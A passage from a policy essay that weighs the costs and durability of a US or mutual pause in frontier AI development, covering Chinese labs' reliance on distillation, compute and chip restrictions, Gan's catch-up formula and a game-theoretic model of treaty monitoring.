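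Others doubt that copying matters that much. According to *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), labs mostly use distilled data as a starting point, and the real gains come from reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Chinese experts could also write the starting data themselves, at greater cost. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* concludes that the copying Anthropic has reported probably had very mixed effects. If these sceptics are right, an American pause would slow Chinese labs by less than ChinaTalk expects.

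A partial test began in autumn 2026. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. On 19 November, a US rule also began to restrict Chinese companies' access to American chips in overseas data centres. Z.ai's next flagship model then missed its planned November release, partly because of the safeguards, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Another source said that if Moonshot loses all its overseas compute, it expects major releases to be a year or more apart instead of six months.

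Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), expects blocks on distillation to hurt minor releases soon, and limits on compute to hurt the large training runs behind flagship models. Because the two restrictions arrived within months of each other, we can't tell from the delays how much each contributed. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the gap could widen to about nine months, well short of 13 months.

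### Limits on inputs and delays to release

ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American labs' inputs, such as compute or the use of AI in research, would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Each step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so a lab that gives up a large share of its compute falls behind less than one might expect.

IFP's figures allow a rough check of ChinaTalk's conclusion. If a 16-fold compute advantage gives a 13-month lead, each halving of compute shortens the lead by about three and a quarter months. American labs that gave up three quarters of the compute they use for capability research would eventually lose six and a half months of their lead. The tenfold cut under the AI Futures Project's minimum shares would shorten it by nearly 11 months. The conclusion therefore looks reasonable for moderate limits, but strict ones would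 leave little margin.

Delaying releases is different because the labs would keep training and only wait longer before letting the public use each model. Suppose Chinese labs gain six months by following American labs closely, and American labs hold each model back for six more months. Chinese labs would then learn from models that were six months older, so the gap between the best models inside the two countries' labs might stay the same or widen. But American capabilities would grow as fast as before, and people could still steal models or hear about new methods.

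Theft also complicates the case for racing. The AI Futures Project points out that American companies can't yet protect their models from foreign governments, so China might steal a superhuman model soon after an American lab built it. Slowing down while improving security could give the United States a larger lead when it matters most.

Chinese labs might also come to rely less on copying. Zhang Yiming, ByteDance's founder, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. One reported reason, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, is that copying Claude could help ByteDance catch up but would hardly ever let it overtake. A long American pause would give other Chinese labs the same reason to do more original research, so estimates based on their current dependence on distillation may overstate how long a paused leader would stay ahead.

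### How long a leader can pause alone

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts this dependence into a formula. The follower's speed is

a + δ · G

where a is the speed of its own research, G is the capability gap, and δ (delta) is the share of the gap that it closes each month by learning from the leader. When the leader stops, the gap narrows and there is less left to learn, so the follower covers the last stretch almost entirely by its own research. It catches up after

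T = ln(1 + u) / δ

months, where u = δG/a compares learning from the leader with own research at the moment the leader stops.

The AI Futures Project estimates that China lags the United States by four to eight months and would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. With a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, the formula gives u ≈ 3.9, which means that about 80 percent of the follower's progress comes from the leader. With an eight-month lead, the share would be 58 percent. Gan's full calculation, in which compute and AI assistance grow, gives 81 percent. These percentages follow from the AI Futures Project's judgements and aren't measurements. ChinaTalk's figures are at least consistent with a one-year catch-up time, because a lab whose own research would leave it 13 months behind needs at most about 13 months to reach the level where the leader stopped.

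If both countries race in Gan's scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 80 percent. A 12-month pause by the leader alone, spent on safety research, lowers this to 29 percent, and a pause by both countries lowers it to 27 percent. Nearly all the benefit of pausing alone depends on Gan's assumption that the first country to finish the climb ends the danger from the other, for instance through some defensive action. If each country's programme instead stays dangerous until it finishes, the leader's pause lowers the probability only from 99 to 94 percent.

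The model also includes the reserve of chips. If the follower keeps going while the leader waits for 36 months, the follower passes the leader during the pause, but the leader still finishes first, in month 39.6. After the pause, the leader makes progress in 3.6 months that would have taken 18 months at the start. The stored compute protects the leader's position but causes the kind of rush that the overhang objection warns about.

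### Why a mutual pause gets harder to keep

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* notes that most people who want a full pause want other countries to join it. Gan asks how long a mutual pause could last if either country might cheat.

If a leading country and a follower both stop capability research but continue safety research and keep adding chips, the gap between their models doesn't change. But a follower that secretly resumes in the second year has more chips than it would have had in the first, so it needs less time to reach the leader's frozen level. This shortens the leader's response window, the time it has to discover the breach and restart.

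To find out when the window becomes too short, Gan gives each country a score for each outcome. Cheating without an answer from the rival scores 3.2, a pause that both sides keep scores 2.5, an open race scores 1.0, and waiting while the rival advances scores 0.6. Inspectors expose a breach at an average rate of m findings a month, so the chance that they expose it within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). If they do, the rival restarts and the cheat gets only the race score. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when

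e^(−mw) · (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0

This requires m to be at least 0.383/w, so halving the window doubles the monitoring needed.

Each country must also gain at least as much from cooperating as it loses by monitoring. Cooperation raises each country's payoff by 1.5 over a race, and monitoring at a rate of m findings a month lowers it by 27m, so neither will accept a rate above about 0.0556. Deterrence is therefore worthwhile only while the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or about 6.9 months.

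| Month of the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Findings a month needed to deter it | Would both countries pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |
| 36 | 3.5 | 0.11 | No |
| 48 | 2.0 | 0.19 | No |

Gan reports the rows up to month 24, and the later rows come from his equation for the follower's progress. The catch-up time passes 6.9 months at month 18.9, and after that monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to either country.

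Two changes would make the agreement last longer. If both countries verifiably did the same safety research, cooperation would be safer and so worth more, which would make cheating less tempting and monitoring easier to justify. In Gan's illustration, this lowers the risk under cooperation from 10 to 6.8 percent, and the agreement then holds to month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. The agreement doesn't break down at that point, because the 36-month pause in his example is so close to its end that a country that cheated couldn't catch up before the scheduled restart. Doubling the cost of monitoring rules out an agreement from the start.

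Deterrence in this sense is weak. At the start of the pause, it requires only a 32 percent chance that inspectors expose a breach in time, so any attempt would have a 68 percent chance of succeeding. A government that wanted to keep the chance of successful cheating to 10 percent or less would need about 0.19 findings a month on the first day, more than three times the rate either country would pay for.

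### Which numbers are assumed

Gan uses the AI Futures Project's judgements about the lag and the catch-up time, and reuses his own earlier assumption about how fast compute grows. He chose the values behind the four scores, the cost of monitoring and a fixed 12-month window for catching a leader that cheats. He says that no evidence guides the values countries place on survival and control. These choices affect the dates but not the general result that the window shrinks while compute grows.

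IFP's compute figure suggests that the agreement would hold for less time than in Gan's main example. In that example, the follower does as much research of its own as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would support, whereas IFP's 16-fold gap implies about 6 percent. Gan also calculates the case of a follower with roughly 7 percent, still six months behind, and finds that the agreement holds only to month 8. The comparison is loose because IFP counts all of the labs' compute, including what Chinese labs rent abroad and may soon lose.

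Gan also assumes that passing the leader's frozen level, even briefly, is a decisive gain. If only finishing the climb first mattered, the follower would gain nothing decisive by cheating, because the leader would still use its reserve of compute to finish in month 39.6. A temporary lead might matter a lot if a country could use it for a cyberattack or to sabotage its rival's programme, but the model doesn't cover how it would do so.

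### Applying the test to five years

The pause in Plan A is meant to last five years. With Gan's main numbers, both countries would find the agreement worth keeping for less than a third of that time. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last just over three years. By the end of the fifth year, the trailing country would need little more than a month to catch up if it cheated, and the agreement would last all five years only if monitoring cost about a sixth of what Gan assumes.

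Safety research alone wouldn't close the gap. Even if it made cooperation completely safe, which no one promises, the necessary window would fall to three months and the agreement would hold only until about month 40.

Slower growth in chips would help more directly. Compute that doubles every six months grows about a thousandfold in five years, and the chip industry is unlikely to deliver that much. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year and everything else stayed the same, the main example would last until about month 31 instead of month 18.9. An agreement that also limited chip purchases would last longer still.

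The test doesn't fit Plan A exactly. Gan's leader stops once AI can fully automate software engineering, while Plan A would pause much later, at the level of top human experts. Plan A would also put the accumulated compute at risk if the deal collapsed, which his model leaves out. And governments could respond to a shrinking window by tightening inspections or restarting sooner, so month 18.9 isn't a forecast of when a treaty would fail. The result still suggests that negotiators shouldn't fix inspection standards for five years. A rule that guaranteed discovery within ten months would work at the start, when catching up takes 12 months, but would be too slow after a year, when it takes 8.6.

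### Dangerous models on consumer hardware

In Bostrom's extreme case, a pause lasts until dangerous models run on consumer hardware, and nobody can govern AI any longer. Inspecting data centres wouldn't help, because someone breaking the agreement wouldn't need one.

How soon this might happen depends mainly on algorithms. Suppose dangerous AI would take a training run of 10^28 FLOP with today's methods. An H100 can do about 10^22 FLOP in a year, a millionth of that. If algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year and chips give 1.49 times as much computing power for the same money each year, then in a little over eight years one machine at the price of an H100 could do the run in a year. If algorithms stopped improving but chips didn't, that would take about 35 years.

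The most direct reply is therefore to restrict research on algorithms, as MIRI's team proposes. In the example, this would gain decades if it worked completely, but it requires the intrusive enforcement that critics of a pause object to. Tightening compute limits over time, as Carlsmith suggests, would only postpone the problem, because the limits would eventually cover ordinary computers.

Another reply is that hardware gets cheaper whether or not anyone pauses. Private computers become able to run a model long before they could train it, so without a pause, dangerous models would reach them mainly because developers train and publish them. Since January 2026 the best models that anyone can download have trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average, according to Epoch AI. During a pause, somebody would first have to train the model in secret or at home. Bostrom could answer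 that without a pause, more advanced AI might by then help protect people from what others run on their own machines, though it is hard to know whether it would. Eight years is still far longer than most proposed pauses, so the objection applies mainly to open-ended pauses and hardly counts against one of two or three years.

### Cheating during a pause and rushing after it

The overhang objection is about a rush to use accumulated chips after a pause ends. Cheating during the pause is a separate problem, although both get worse as the stock of chips grows. Lifting the limit gradually would prevent most of the rush, but it would not stop someone from running a secret programme. Better inspections would help against secret programmes but would not prevent a legal rush.

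If the leading country pauses alone for less than a year, neither problem is severe, provided its lead is as large as the estimates suggest. The backlog is modest and the rival probably can't catch up in time. The rush is the more serious worry for a national cap on training runs that lasts several years, doesn't restrict research on algorithms, and then suddenly expires or is struck down in court. The rush could happen even if everyone complied with the cap.

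For a pause of several years between rival countries, the risk of cheating is a stronger objection than overhang. It assumes only that a temporary lead is worth having, regardless of how dangerous rapid progress is. Monitoring also has to improve every year to keep deterring cheating. The objection is strongest when the rivals have similar amounts of compute and keep buying chips.

A broken agreement could also set off a severe rush. If compute had grown 2.5-fold a year through a five-year pause, a leader in Gan's model that resumed giving half its compute to capability research would finish the 18-month climb in about three months. If compute had instead doubled every six months, the climb would take less than a month.
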